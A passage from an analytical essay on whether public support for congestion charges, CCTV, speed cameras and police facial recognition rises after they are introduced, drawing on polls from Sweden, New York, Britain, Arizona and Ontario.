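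Gothenburg therefore fits a policy ratchet but not an opinion ratchet. The charge survived a majority vote against it and then increased, while support rose and then fell when people got a reason to reconsider. It is less certain why support fell, because the higher charge and the argument over the tunnel came at about the same time and the poll can't separate their effects.

Stockholm's politicians expanded their charge as well. In 2013, more than 70% of city residents supported the existing system, but only 47% wanted to extend it to the Essinge bypass, a busy motorway that was still free to use. The extension and a 75% increase in the peak charge took effect in January 2016, with hardly any criticism in the media. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, a later review of both cities, reports that public support declined slightly after the revisions.

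Lyon charged drivers for a short period in 1997, then dropped the charge because the public disliked it. Researchers rarely track opinion for long in cities that abandon a charge early, so the well-studied cases overrepresent places where the charge survived.

### Telling people that others came round

Frondel, Helmers and Sommer (2025), in *Fostering the Acceptance of Congestion Charges*, tested whether people could be persuaded to accept a charge in advance by hearing that acceptance had grown elsewhere. In late 2022, they randomly assigned 15,822 people in seven European countries to three groups. One group read that congestion charges had become more popular after cities like Stockholm and Gothenburg introduced them, another read about the effects on traffic and pollution, and the third read neither. Everyone then said whether they would approve of a congestion charge.

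Hearing about the change in opinion raised approval in six of the seven countries, by between 3 and 9 points. Approval went from 34% to 41% in the UK, from 34% to 43% in Germany and from 18% to 28% in France. In Poland it fell by about a point. The uncertainty in any one country is large, and the UK effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points. Overall, hearing that other people had become more supportive of charges raised approval nearly as much as hearing that charges reduce traffic.

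This shift is smaller than the one in the Swedish cities, and Frondel and colleagues measured it minutes after people had read the text. Still, it suggests that hearing about a ratchet can by itself affect opinion. A government that says everyone eventually gets used to such measures may win some support before anyone has done so.

In the same experiment, support fell as the price rose. When British respondents were asked whether they would pay a specific daily charge, 47% accepted £2 and 24% accepted £10. A city that starts with a low charge and raises it later shouldn't expect the early support to carry over.

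### New York

New York began charging most drivers $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. Supporters were hoping for a repeat of Stockholm. Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025), from an outlet that campaigns for the toll, reproduced a chart of the "Valley of Political Death", the dip in approval that charging plans go through just before launch, and announced that New York was almost out of it. The polls give a less tidy picture:

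| Date | Pollster | Group | For the toll | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Quinnipiac | City | 42% | 52% |
| December 2024 | Siena | City | 32% | 56% |
| March 2025 | Siena | City | 42% | 35% |
| March 2025 | Quinnipiac | City | 41% | 54% |
| January 2019 | Siena | State | 52% | not given |
| December 2024 | Siena | State | 29% | 51% |
| March 2025 | Siena | State | 33% | 40% |
| May 2025 | Siena | State | 39% | 41% |
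| June 2025 | Siena | State | 37% | 44% |

The most striking change is in Siena's figures for the city, where support for the toll went from 24 points behind opposition to 7 points ahead in three months. Part of that change may come from the question's wording. In December people said whether they supported or opposed the toll. In March, as the pollster explained to NY1 (2025), they first heard that Governor Kathy Hochul said it was working and should remain, and that President Trump called it an unfair tax and wanted it eliminated. In a heavily Democratic city, people could easily have responded to Trump's involvement rather than to the toll itself. The sample was also small, with 312 of the 806 voters living in the city (Newsmax, 2025), so the margin of error on each city figure is around 7 points.

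Quinnipiac's poll from the same week found no such swing. SupplyChainBrain reports that 41% were in favor and 54% against, even though the toll zone already had about 60,000 fewer cars a day. Quinnipiac had found almost the same result seven years earlier, and Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers' Opinion of Congestion Pricing* (2018) remarked that about 40% of city voters always seemed to say yes. The baseline also matters for the state, where Streetsblog NYC's *Poll* (2019) reported that 52% of residents backed the idea when it was still years away. None of Siena's statewide polls in the first half of 2025 came near that level.

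Polls found more support for the toll when the question mentioned Trump. A month after the toll began, 6 in 10 of the 1,200 registered voters in a Morning Consult poll wanted it to continue when asked whether Trump should allow it to (CBS News, *6 in 10 say they want NYC congestion pricing to continue*). But by June the recovery in Siena's statewide figures had stalled, with the change from May within the margin of error. Siena College (2025) found that Democrats favored keeping the toll by 51% to 30%, while three-quarters of Republicans wanted it ended.

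Public support for congestion pricing in New York probably recovered after a dip, but the polls up to June 2025 don't show that it ended up higher than before the fight over the plan began. Politicians changed their positions more than the public did. *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) recounts how the governor paused the plan, revived it at a lower price and became its most visible champion once Trump attacked it. The issue remains partisan. In October 2026 a suburban congressman was still calling the plan a cash grab, which Komanoff (2026) complained about in *Rep. Lawler Calls Congestion Pricing 'A Cash Grab'*.

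### British street cameras

Around the turn of the century, the British government set aside £170 million for 684 CCTV projects. *Assessing the impact of CCTV* (Gill and Spriggs, 2005), which the government also paid for, evaluated 13 of them. Researchers surveyed the public in 12 areas, nine residential and three in town or city centers, before and after the cameras went up. The table shows the share who were very or fairly happy about having cameras. For the eight residential areas with figures, it also shows the share who expected crime to fall with CCTV and the share who later thought it had fallen. The area names are pseudonyms.

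| Area | Happy with cameras: before | After | Crime would fall: before | Crime had fallen: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Outskirts | 94% | 91% | 78% | 49% |
| North City | 96% | 96% | – | – |
| South City | 79% | 81% | – | – |
| Shire Town | 93% | 80% | – | – |
| Northern Estate | 79% | 77% | 82% | 70% |
| Westcap Estate | 88% | 79% | 81% | 55% |
| Eastcap Estate | 80% | 72% | – | – |
| Dual Estate, Area A | 89% | 69% | 78% | 44% |
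| Dual Estate, Area B | 95% | 93% | 81% | 27% |
| Southcap Estate | 93% | 92% | 80% | 66% |
| Deploy Estate, Area E | 96% | 89% | 80% | 41% |
| Deploy Estate, Area F | 95% | 90% | 79% | 35% |

According to the study's summary, support fell in nine areas, significantly in five. The detailed figures show falls in eleven of the twelve areas, one of them by only a tenth of a point, with six marked as significant. The markings are puzzling, because a 2-point fall in Northern Estate is marked as significant and a 9.5-point fall in Westcap Estate is not. The consistency of the falls is better evidence. If support were as likely to rise as to fall in each area, eleven or more falls out of twelve would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. The support figures cover only places that got cameras, so a national change in opinion could still have caused the falls.

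Support nevertheless remained high, staying above 70% everywhere except Area A, where it fell from 89% to 69%. Someone who saw only the second survey would have concluded that the British were very content with the cameras.

Gill and Spriggs attribute the decline to disappointment. About 80% of residents had expected crime to fall, and far fewer thought afterward that it had. People were also less likely to think that the police responded faster. Before installation, 15% on average said they would start going to places they had been avoiding. In the residential areas, between 2% and 7% later said they had done so. Privacy concerns don't explain the decline. Between 12% and 23% of people in each area saw the cameras as a threat to privacy or civil liberties before installation, and in most areas that share then fell by 2 to 7 points. In *Public Perceptions of CCTV in Residential Areas*, Gill,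 Bryan and Allen (2007) also attribute the decline to disappointment, based on eight of the residential areas, but their surveys come from the same evaluation and so don't add independent evidence.

Disappointment is a better explanation for the general fall in support than for the differences between areas. In Area B, the share of residents who thought the cameras reduced crime fell from 81% to 27%, but support barely changed. In Area A, that share fell less, yet support fell the most. Across the eight areas with both figures, the two falls were almost uncorrelated (about 0.15). Perhaps residents of Area B valued the cameras for another reason, such as providing evidence after a crime, or thought they were harmless even if they did little.

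Residents' views of the cameras also didn't simply follow changes in crime. People turned against the cameras most in Area A, even though recorded crime there fell by 32% and the share of people who said they had been victims fell by 22 percentage points, the largest improvement in the study. Overall, the evaluation found little evidence that CCTV reduced crime. Only two of the 13 systems with crime data showed a significant drop compared with a control area, and something other than the cameras could explain one of those.

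### Two places where support went up

Peter Squires, a criminologist at the University of Brighton, ran two smaller studies with a different result. *An Evaluation of the Ilford Town Centre CCTV system* (Squires, 1998) found that support for the cameras in Ilford, a town center in east London, rose from 92.6% before installation to 95.2% eight months after the launch. With 750 and 782 respondents, the rise would be just large enough to be statistically significant if both samples were random.

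The two samples were recruited differently. Squires recruited part of the first through large local employers, many of whose parent companies had supported or sponsored the scheme, while all of the second came from street interviews. That may have made the first figure too favorable and hidden some of the rise. In both surveys the street interviewers worked beside a police crime prevention caravan, which could have encouraged polite answers. In the second sample, 30% didn't know the town center had cameras, so the 95% figure partly measures what people thought of CCTV in general.

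Recorded crime in the area covered by Ilford's cameras was 15% lower in the second half of 1997 than a year earlier, and people guessed that most offenses had become less common. This fits the idea that support lasts where a system seems to work.

Whitehawk, a council estate in Brighton with a reputation for crime, fits this pattern less well. It got ten cameras in the summer of 1998. *An Independent Evaluation of the Installation of CCTV Cameras for Crime Prevention* (Squires, 2003) compared 243 interviews from before with a similar number from about a year later. The share of residents who called the cameras a good idea rose by about 3 points to 91%, but the share who thought they would prevent crime fell by 12 points to 65%. Before installation, 68% expected to feel safer; afterward, 42% said they did. Nine in ten now said they would prefer more police on foot, almost 20 points more than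 before. Some residents doubted that anyone was watching the screens or that the cameras were on.

The rise in support is too small to be strong evidence that opinions changed. Its margin of error is about 5 points, and the later sample was older, with 69% having lived on the estate for more than ten years, compared with 47% in the first. Older residents liked the cameras most, while more people under 20 opposed them than favored them. This difference between the samples could easily explain the whole rise.

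Recorded crime in Whitehawk kept rising, and over the whole period it rose faster than on a similar estate nearby without cameras. Residents nonetheless believed that most kinds of offense had become slightly less common. After the study ended, young men on the estate clashed with police in what locals called a riot, and the footage helped to identify and convict some of them. The police felt that this alone had justified the cameras. Cameras bought to prevent crime were now also valued as a source of evidence, which would make it harder to argue for removing them on the grounds that crime had risen.

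### Why the two cases differ

Direct observation seems to have guided opinion less than one would expect in both Sweden and Britain. Drivers in Stockholm noticed emptier streets, but those who crossed the charging line most often, and had the best view of the traffic, hardly changed their minds about whether the charge worked. That belief changed most among people without a car. In Britain, residents couldn't see burglaries that didn't happen, and their opinions didn't follow the crime trend. Residents of Area A gave the cameras little credit while crime fell, and residents of Whitehawk thought things were improving while crime rose.

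People's prior expectations probably matter more. Stockholm residents had expected packed trains, jammed ring roads and technical failures, but life went on much as usual. Fears eased with experience in both Sweden and Britain, including fears about privacy in most of the British areas. But British residents also started with high hopes that cameras would cut crime, which left room for disappointment.

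Starting levels explain another part of the difference. Support has much more room to grow in a city where 34% support a charge than on an estate where 95% are happy with cameras. But three of the British areas started at around 80%, and their support changed by +3, −2 and −8 points, nothing like the Swedish rise. If status quo bias increased support for the cameras, disappointment canceled out the increase. Or the bias may have had little effect, because CCTV was already so common in Britain that people treated it as normal before it reached their own street.

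A road charge is an imperfect stand-in for surveillance, because drivers learn far more from paying it than passers-by learn from a police camera. Also, the Swedish surveys asked about paying to drive, and hardly anyone in the public debate seems to have been thinking about the licence-plate readers.

In both rounds of the Gothenburg survey, people rated how far they agreed that automated speed cameras are a reasonable way to save lives. After they had been driving past plate-reading cameras for almost a year, support for the congestion charge had risen by 17 points, but the average rating for speed cameras had only gone from 5.4 to 5.5 out of 7. One might have expected the two to rise together, because people who dislike speed cameras tend to dislike congestion charges too.

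## Why do speed cameras have majority support in surveys and lose referendums?

In American communities with speed cameras, surveys usually find that most drivers support them. But in referendums on traffic cameras, voters have often chosen to get rid of them. Traffic cameras cost drivers money and give opponents a reason to organize, so they are a harder test of an opinion ratchet than street cameras.

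### Surveys around deployment

Researchers surveyed drivers in Scottsdale, Arizona, and Montgomery County, Maryland, before and after speed cameras were deployed there. The table shows the share of drivers who supported the cameras.

| Cameras | Before | After | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottsdale, city streets | 55% (1996) | 65% (1997) | 68% (1999) |
| Scottsdale, Loop 101 freeway | 63% | 77% | – |
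| Montgomery County, residential streets | 58% | 64% (2009) | 62% (2014) |

The first row comes from Behavior Research Center's *Attitudes Towards Photo Radar Among City of Scottsdale Licensed Drivers* (1997) and its 1999 update. A camera company, American Traffic Systems, paid for both. The other surveys come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that auto insurers fund.

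Support for Scottsdale's city cameras rose mostly in the first year, when opposition fell from 39% to 23%. The later surveys each reached just over 400 drivers. If the 1996 survey was about as large, the 13-point rise over the whole period has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is probably real, though the last 3 points of it could easily be chance.

The same surveys show why it is risky to ask people what changed their minds. Behavior Research Center (1999) told drivers that collisions had fallen by 4% across the city and by 20% where the cameras were, and 12% said this made them less favorable to the cameras. Because a fall in collisions is an unlikely reason to turn against the cameras, these drivers were probably just repeating that they disliked them, which is the response substitution that Graham and Coppock describe.

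The freeway camera pilot ran for nine months in 2006, with six cameras along eight miles of road. *Evaluation of automated speed enforcement on Loop 101 freeway in Scottsdale, Arizona* (Retting, Kyrychenko and McCartt, 2008) found that the odds of a vehicle going at least 11 mph over the limit fell by 88%. Support rose by 14 points, but Scottsdale had used cameras on city streets since about 1997, so the 63% who wanted them on the freeway before the pilot already knew the technology.

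Montgomery County has the longest record. Its program began in 2007, and seven and a half years later support was only 4 points above its starting level. The 2014 survey covered 900 drivers, and a 4-point change between two surveys of that size is within the margin of error, so the county's figures are better evidence that support can last than that it grows.

None of these surveys had a control area. As a rough comparison, a 2021 national survey cited by IIHS found that 45% of American drivers supported using cameras to ticket people going more than 10 mph over the limit on residential streets. Support in Montgomery County was well above that in 2014, but it was already 58% before the cameras arrived. People in places that install cameras may have supported them more to begin with.

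### What voters did

Houston voted to end its red-light camera program in 2010 by about 53% to 47%. Cleveland voted against traffic cameras in 2014 by more than three to one, and Tucson, Arizona, did so in 2015 by roughly two to one. Ballotpedia's *Local red light cameras on the ballot* lists about 20 measures between 2009 and 2015, including those in Houston and Tucson. Many of these measures concerned only red-light cameras, which people may judge differently from speed cameras.

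Arizona voters then approved Proposition 319 in a statewide vote on November 3, 2026, with 61% in favor, according to ABC15's *Arizona voters will decide the future of photo enforcement cameras* (2026). The measure's text, in the Arizona Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 1004* (2026), lets a city or state agency use speed and red-light cameras only if it has signed a contract by December 31, 2026. Cities with a contract must then ask their own voters whether to continue. If the voters refuse, the city has 90 days to stop, and if they agree, it can keep its cameras for ten years before it has to ask again.

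Official documents point to November 2028 for the local votes. The measure calls for a vote at the next general election after it takes effect, and the Arizona Secretary of State (2026) used the phrase "next regular general election" on the ballot. State law, in the Arizona Legislature's *16-211. General election*, puts general elections in even-numbered years. The renewal vote must also take place at a general election exactly ten years after the first vote, which rules out 2027 because 2037 is an odd-numbered year. Arizona PBS's *Proposition 319* (2026) nevertheless gives November 2027, and The Phoenix Focal's *Arizona Voters Approve Prop 319, Forcing Local Ballot Fights Over Traffic Cameras* (2026) gives the same date as likely.

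Proposition 319 is a policy ratchet against cameras. A city can give up its cameras at any time, but after the end of 2026 a city without a contract can't get them. The text also gives a city no way to bring cameras back after its voters reject them. Undoing this would be difficult, because Arizona's constitution lets the legislature amend a voter-approved law only by a three-quarters vote and only to further the law's purpose.

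Tucson had no speed cameras, and the deadline forced its city council to decide whether to bring them back. The council turned down its last chance to sign a contract, citing low public support (Cree, 2026, *Tucson City Council votes down potential return of speed cameras*).

Speed cameras have nevertheless spread, from four American communities in 1995 to 211 in 2023, by IIHS's count. Lost referendums have removed cameras from some cities without stopping other places from adopting them.

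### Did the surveys miss the people who vote?

If opponents of cameras are more likely to vote than supporters, cameras could have majority support in a survey and still lose a referendum. But the difference in turnout would have to be very large. In Scottsdale in 1999, 68% of drivers supported the cameras and 25% opposed them. Even if every opponent had voted, a proposal to ban the cameras would have passed only if fewer than 37% of supporters had voted.

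The usual differences between voters and non-voters should also raise support for cameras in referendums. Older people vote more, and in the Behavior Research Center survey, support was 73% among drivers aged 55 and over and 61% among those under 35. Most camera surveys also leave out non-drivers, who can still vote. In a 2012 IIHS survey of 801 Washington, D.C., residents, 90% of those who hadn't driven in the city in the past month supported speed cameras, compared with 71% of those who had.

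Party turnout doesn't explain the Arizona result either. Republican legislators put Proposition 319 on the ballot, but Fischer (2026) reports in *Arizona voters approved most GOP-backed ballot measures* that the same voters gave Democrats control of both houses of the legislature.

Where people live may matter more than whether they vote. In the Arizona Legislature's *SB 1624*, budget staff list eight cities and towns that use traffic cameras, including Phoenix, Mesa and Scottsdale. More than half of Arizonans live somewhere else, so a statewide vote included many people who didn't live with the cameras. Their views may have been closer to the national 45% than to the figures from Scottsdale. This can't explain the results in Houston, Cleveland or Tucson, where residents voted on their own city's cameras.

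### Do fines turn people against the cameras?

Montgomery County's speed cameras kept majority support even as the number of ticketed drivers, who have a reason to oppose them, grew each year. *Evaluation of Montgomery County's Safe Speed Program* (Romer, Trombka and Downie, 2009) reports that the cameras ticketed more than half a million vehicles in just over two years. By 2014, most drivers had received a ticket or knew someone who had, and 62% still favored the cameras, according to *Effects of automated speed enforcement in Montgomery County, Maryland, on vehicle speeds* (2016).

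Montgomery County's system was fairly lenient. The fine was $40, insurers were not told about it, and drivers got a ticket only if they were going at least 11 mph over the limit. Two-thirds of the ticketed vehicles got only one ticket. Public opinion could change differently in a city with higher fines or a lower speed threshold. Ticketed drivers in the county may also have turned against the cameras while other residents became more favorable.

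Anger about fines may depend on what people think the fines are for. According to the text of Proposition 319, law enforcement should not exist to raise revenue. Its sponsor, Senator Wendy Rogers, made the same point more bluntly in *Vote YES on Prop 319 to BAN Photo Radar. It's a Scam!*, where she described cities splitting ticket money with out-of-state camera companies.

Montgomery County's accounts show how easily a safety program can look like a business. The contractor received $16.25 for each paid ticket, about 40% of the fine. Revenue rose from $12.5 million in the program's first full year to $18.6 million in the next, and the county budgeted for $29.4 million the year after. Revenue grew because the county kept adding cameras. Romer and colleagues found that the average fixed camera issued 78% fewer tickets a year after it started. A resident who saw only the revenue totals might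 conclude that the county depended on people speeding. Residents couldn't easily find any of these figures, and Romer and colleagues recommended that the county publish them in an accessible form.

Support held up in Montgomery County even as camera revenue grew, so suspicion that the cameras are there to raise money probably reduces support most when a campaign draws attention to it. But there is little evidence that this suspicion decides referendums. Campaigners use the argument because they expect it to work, and voters may have had other reasons for opposing the cameras.

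Concern about surveillance is another possible reason. In the Arizona Secretary of State's *Proposition 319* (2026), the official collection of arguments for the measure, one supporter wrote of "unaccountable machines feeding a surveillance state". An opinion piece in the Arizona Daily Star urged a yes vote to rein in license plate readers. This complaint was much less prominent in the 1990s. Among Scottsdale drivers who remembered publicity about the cameras in 1997, only 4% recalled hearing that they were unfair or violated people's rights. People who accepted cameras that catch speeders may see them differently once similar cameras record where everyone drives.

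### Surveys and ballots ask different things

Survey questions often describe cameras in a favorable setting, such as residential streets, or limit their use to serious speeding. Voters in Houston, Cleveland and Tucson were deciding on their own city's program, with its actual fines and contractor. Someone can support cameras outside schools and vote against the ones at a busy intersection.

Proposition 319 was different again, because a yes vote meant both banning new systems and letting residents decide about existing ones. A person who liked the cameras in Mesa might have voted yes because they thought Mesa's voters should have a say. Rogers may have encouraged this by writing that a city wanting a new system would need its voters' approval first, although the measure bars new systems even where local voters want them. The share of Arizonans who want the cameras gone is therefore probably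 lower than 61%, though we can't tell by how much.

A referendum also follows a campaign, while a survey includes many people who have hardly thought about the subject. Views on cameras seem fairly easy to change. When Behavior Research Center read Scottsdale drivers the city's favorable crash figures, support rose from 68% to about 80%. A campaign against cameras might lower support by as much. That would still leave about 56% in favor in Scottsdale, but support in a place that started at 60% would fall to about 48%, enough to lose a vote.

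Campaigners for cameras can also use safety evidence. Opponents of Arizona's Proposition 319 cited crash reductions of 20% to 54% in arguments collected by the Secretary of State. Arizona voters heard both sides, and the measure still passed comfortably.

### Referendums are not a random sample

Opponents in Houston, Cleveland and Tucson had to collect signatures to force a vote. They had reason to do so only where they thought they could win, and by then they had volunteers and an argument ready. Referendums therefore tend to happen where many people object to the cameras. Surveys have the opposite bias, because researchers and camera companies tend to study programs that are running well enough to evaluate. A comparison of Scottsdale's surveys with Houston's referendum is thus weak evidence of how the same people would answer a pollster and then vote.

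This selection and the difference in questions are probably the largest part of the explanation. Selection can explain close results such as Houston's even if nobody there changed their mind, because a small shift is enough when a city is evenly divided before the campaign. It explains Cleveland less well, where the vote was so lopsided that there was probably a good deal of hostility before the campaign, even if the campaign was very effective.

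Selection also matters less for Proposition 319, because no one had to gather signatures. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' *SCR1004*, the governor had vetoed a similar bill the year before, and legislators sent this one to the voters instead. They no doubt expected it to pass, but they couldn't choose only the cities where cameras were most unpopular.

A proper test would compare a referendum with a survey that used the ballot's wording in the same city within a few weeks of the vote. The closest case is Gothenburg, where a poll taken just after the lost referendum put support about 6 points above the vote. A gap that size would reverse the result in Houston, but not in Tucson or Cleveland.

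### Cameras can go without a vote

Even without a referendum, a program with majority support can end. Scottsdale's freeway pilot ended despite 77% support, and state law now prohibits traffic cameras on state highways, which include Loop 101. Politicians may misjudge public opinion. In 1999, when 68% of Scottsdale drivers supported the city's cameras, only 25% of them thought that most other drivers did. Officials who get the same impression from angry callers could easily conclude that removing cameras would be popular.

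Ontario, Canada, is a larger example. In March 2025, 73% of drivers there supported speed cameras in a survey for CAA, the Canadian motoring association. Premier Doug Ford called the cameras a cash grab, and his government banned them across the province that November. In a December poll, 49% of respondents said the ban was wrong and 38% said it was right.

Soon after the ban removed Toronto's cameras, the share of drivers going well over the limit rose from 2.0% to 8.1%. In Arizona, Retting and colleagues found that speeds on Loop 101 also increased soon after the pilot stopped. People in both places could see what effect the cameras had had, which should have given some of them a reason to want the cameras back.

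### Did people come to prefer having no cameras?

Status quo bias predicts that support for speed cameras will fall after they are removed, and at first sight Ontario fits this well. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's figures imply that support would fall 18 points, from 73% to 55%. In December, 49% opposed the ban on cameras, or 56% excluding people who took neither side.

But these two surveys can't show that anyone changed their mind. The March survey covered drivers' opinions of cameras, while the December poll covered whether the government had been right to ban them. Someone who likes speed cameras might still accept the ban because they trust the premier or think speed bumps would work better, and someone who dislikes them might object to the province overruling its cities. In Pew Research Center's experiment on government surveillance, different descriptions of the same program moved support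 by 25 points, so wording alone could account for the whole 24-point gap between 73% and 49%.

The timing is also a problem. Status quo bias could have appeared within a month, if it works as quickly as it seemed to in Stockholm, and the argument over the ban could still have dominated people's answers. The premier's supporters may have been defending the decision, much as New Yorkers' answers about the congestion toll seemed to depend on whether the question mentioned Trump.

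Tucson has been without cameras for much longer, and the council still thought in 2026 that the public didn't want them. Residents had already voted against them by a wide margin while the cameras were in use. Low support eleven years later could mean that people got used to having no cameras, as status quo bias predicts, or that they never liked them.

The results in Houston, Cleveland and Tucson show that status quo bias has limits. In all three cities the cameras were already operating when people voted, so the bias should have favored keeping them, but it wasn't strong enough to save them.

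Arizona's local votes will offer a better test if pollsters ask residents of Mesa and the other camera cities whether they support the cameras, once before the campaigns begin and again a year after the vote. If support falls in cities that switch their cameras off and holds steady in cities that keep them, status quo bias would be a good explanation. If support rises in cities that switch them off, people probably missed the cameras.

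## Has support for police facial recognition grown with its use?

British police use facial recognition far more than they did in 2020, but public support for it has hardly changed. About four in five people are comfortable with it, as in 2020. In London, where police now scan millions of faces a year, support fell between 2025 and 2026. Fewer people now trust the police to use the technology responsibly.

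### How quickly use has spread

After a crime, every police force in England and Wales can use retrospective facial recognition to compare a picture of a suspect, for instance from CCTV, with custody photos. Live facial recognition is less common. Its camera is usually on a van, and an officer reviews any match before approaching the person.

*England* (2026), by the European civil liberties monitor Statewatch, lists 14 police forces out of 43 that had used live facial recognition by mid-2026. At least four of them had started in the previous six months. The government announced ten vans with the technology in 2025 and has since promised 40 more, enough for every force to have one.

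The Metropolitan Police (Met), London's main force, scanned more than three million faces in about a year, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, and another 1.7 million in the first four months of 2026. The Met counted 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025 in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) puts the total from the start of 2024 to May 2026 at about 2,500. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Met fixed cameras to lampposts instead of vans and monitored them remotely. In May 2026 it used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time.

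The Met made about one arrest for every 3,000 faces it scanned, and its false alert rate of 0.0003% meant roughly ten mistaken alerts in the year. Few passers-by will see an arrest or a mistaken alert, so Londoners have to judge the system mostly from the news, police publicity and what they already think of the police.

### Support in London

The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the Met, interviews more than 19,000 Londoners a year. The table shows the share who supported using live facial recognition to find serious or violent offenders.

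| Period | Support |
|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | 80% |
| January to March 2025 | 85% |
| Year to June 2025 | 84% |
| Year to June 2026 | 77% |

The 2022 figure comes from a MOPAC summary of a single quarter. The early 2025 figure, which covers several uses of the technology, appears in Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. MOPAC's *Public Voice Performance Overview* reports the 77% as a fall of 7 points, which implies 84% the year before.

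That fall is the most reliable change in the table because it compares two full years of interviews. MOPAC estimates the sampling error on a yearly figure at about 1 point, so the error on the change is about 1.4 points. The real fall was probably between 5.5 and 8.5 points.

The earlier rise is less certain. In 2022 MOPAC reported support for identifying "serious criminals", while in its early 2026 questionnaire MOPAC asked about people who commit "violent or other serious offences". The 2022 interviews also took place while MOPAC was returning from telephone to face-to-face interviewing after the pandemic, which it warns may affect comparisons. Either change could produce a 4-point difference. The changes also make it hard to say whether support is now lower than in 2022 or about the same, but nothing suggests that it is higher.

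These figures probably overstate support, at least if the earlier questions resembled the current one. In MOPAC's *Public Attitude Survey (PAS) Q4 2025-26*, interviewers begin by telling people that the technology "helps to prevent and detect crime" and that the system immediately deletes the image of anyone who doesn't match the watchlist. They don't mention that the system can make mistakes. A separate 2026 Opinium poll found 70% of Londoners in favor, and Jaffer's *'Proper oversight' needed for police using facial recognition technology* reports that two-thirds worried that errors could get people into trouble unfairly. The favorable introduction distorts the trend less than the level of support, as long as interviewers read the same one every year.

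### Why did support in London fall?

A scandal is an obvious possible explanation. On October 1, 2025, the BBC program *Panorama* aired an investigation into the culture and behavior of officers at Charing Cross police station in central London. The share of Londoners who said they could trust the Met fell from 74% in the year to June 2025 to 70% in the year to June 2026.

In late 2022, people who distrusted the Met were around 25 points less likely to support facial recognition than people who trusted it. But the 4-point fall in trust can explain little of the 7-point fall in support. If 4% of Londoners went from trusting the Met to distrusting it, and each became 25 points less likely to support facial recognition, overall support would fall by only 1 point (0.04 × 25), leaving 6 points unexplained.

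The timing doesn't fit well either. MOPAC (2026) tracked trust weekly and found that it was 70% to 75% before the program, dropped to about 65% for around 12 weeks, and recovered in January. If support for facial recognition had fallen only during those 12 weeks, it would have had to fall by about 30 points to lower the full-year average by 7. The loss of support must have lasted longer than the dip in trust, or started for some other reason.

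The exposé could still have had an effect that the trust question doesn't measure. The share of Londoners who thought the police used stop and search fairly fell 5 points over the year, and in early 2026, after trust had recovered, it was the lowest MOPAC had recorded. People can trust the Met as an organization again and still be wary of its officers' powers, and that wariness could easily extend to facial recognition.

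The share of Londoners worried about crime also fell, from 47% to 43%. People who feel they have enough policing may want less of it, as in Wlezien's thermostat model.

Another possibility is that the cameras have moved into places where people like them less. The UK's interior ministry surveyed a random sample of 3,920 people in England and Wales in January 2025. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports how many thought live facial recognition was acceptable in different places:

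| Location | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Airports | 81% |
| Train and bus stations | 70% |
| Protests | 64% |
| Shopping centers and high streets | 61% |
| Public parks | 45% |
| Residential streets | 37% |

Crime rates also made a large difference. In high-crime areas, 45% thought live facial recognition was always acceptable, compared with 14% in low-crime areas. If police start with the busiest and most dangerous places and then spread out, general support can fall even if nobody changes their mind about where the cameras belong. A Londoner who pictured a van outside a station in 2022 might picture cameras on lampposts in 2026.

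The surveys can't separate these explanations. A broad dislike of police technology seems less likely, since 85% to 87% of Londoners supported each of three police uses of drones in early 2026. But the drone questions were new, so support for those uses may also have been falling.

The fall in support matters more than its cause when judging whether opinion ratchets. Even if support did grow by 4 points between 2022 and 2025, it had lost that whole gain a year later.

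### The police kept expanding

Public support for live facial recognition in London was already at 80% in late 2022, before most of the resulting arrests. In *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, which sets out plans to extend the technology across the West End, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, cites support of around 80% and attributes it to the technology's results. Those results may have helped to keep support high, but they can't be why most Londoners supported the technology in the first place.

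Other politicians and officials have also supported police facial recognition. The government announced its 40 extra vans before the end of its own 12-week public consultation on the technology. The elected London Assembly backed the technology, provided that the police use it lawfully and transparently, and asked the mayor to find out whether each borough supported it (*Mayor should gauge London Boroughs' support for Live Facial Recognition*, 2026).

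The expansion of police facial recognition while support fell may reflect a policy ratchet, or politicians may be following public opinion, since 77% still support it. It would be stronger evidence of a ratchet if police kept adding cameras after most people had turned against them.

### Comfort held steady while trust fell

The psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray asked the same questions in 2020 and January 2026, and the University of Reading has published their main results:

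| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with police using it to search for people on watchlists | 79% | almost 80% |
| Trust the police to use it responsibly | 63% | about 55% |
| Agree with its use in criminal investigations | 90% | 89% |
| Agree with its use to search for missing people | 86% | 89% |

The surveys included 1,107 people in 2020 and 1,001 in 2026. With samples of this size, the change in comfort has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a rise of more than 4 or 5 points is unlikely. Support for Stockholm's congestion charge grew by more than that in a few months.

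The fall in trust is clearer. Its interval is:

(0.63 − 0.55) ± 1.96 × √[0.63 × 0.37/1,107 + 0.55 × 0.45/1,001] = 0.08 ± 0.042

Trust therefore fell by roughly 4 to 12 points. The 2020 survey covered the whole UK and the 2026 survey only England and Wales, but this can't explain the entire fall. Scotland and Northern Ireland have about 11% of the UK's population. Even if every respondent there had trusted the police in 2020, trust in England and Wales would have been about 58%, still 3 points above the 2026 figure. With any realistic level of trust in Scotland and Northern Ireland, the difference in coverage has very little effect.

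This loss of trust may stem from a wider decline in trust in the police, rather than from facial recognition itself. MOPAC's review of national crime survey data shows that trust in local police has fallen since 2018–19, both in London and across England and Wales. People who trust the police less in general will probably also trust them less with any particular tool.

In 2020, 79% of people were comfortable with police use of facial recognition and 63% said they trusted the police to use it responsibly, so at least 16% were comfortable without saying they had that trust. By 2026 that minimum had risen to about 25%. Some of these people may think the technology is useful enough to have even if they doubt the police will use it responsibly. Others may be resigned to the cameras.

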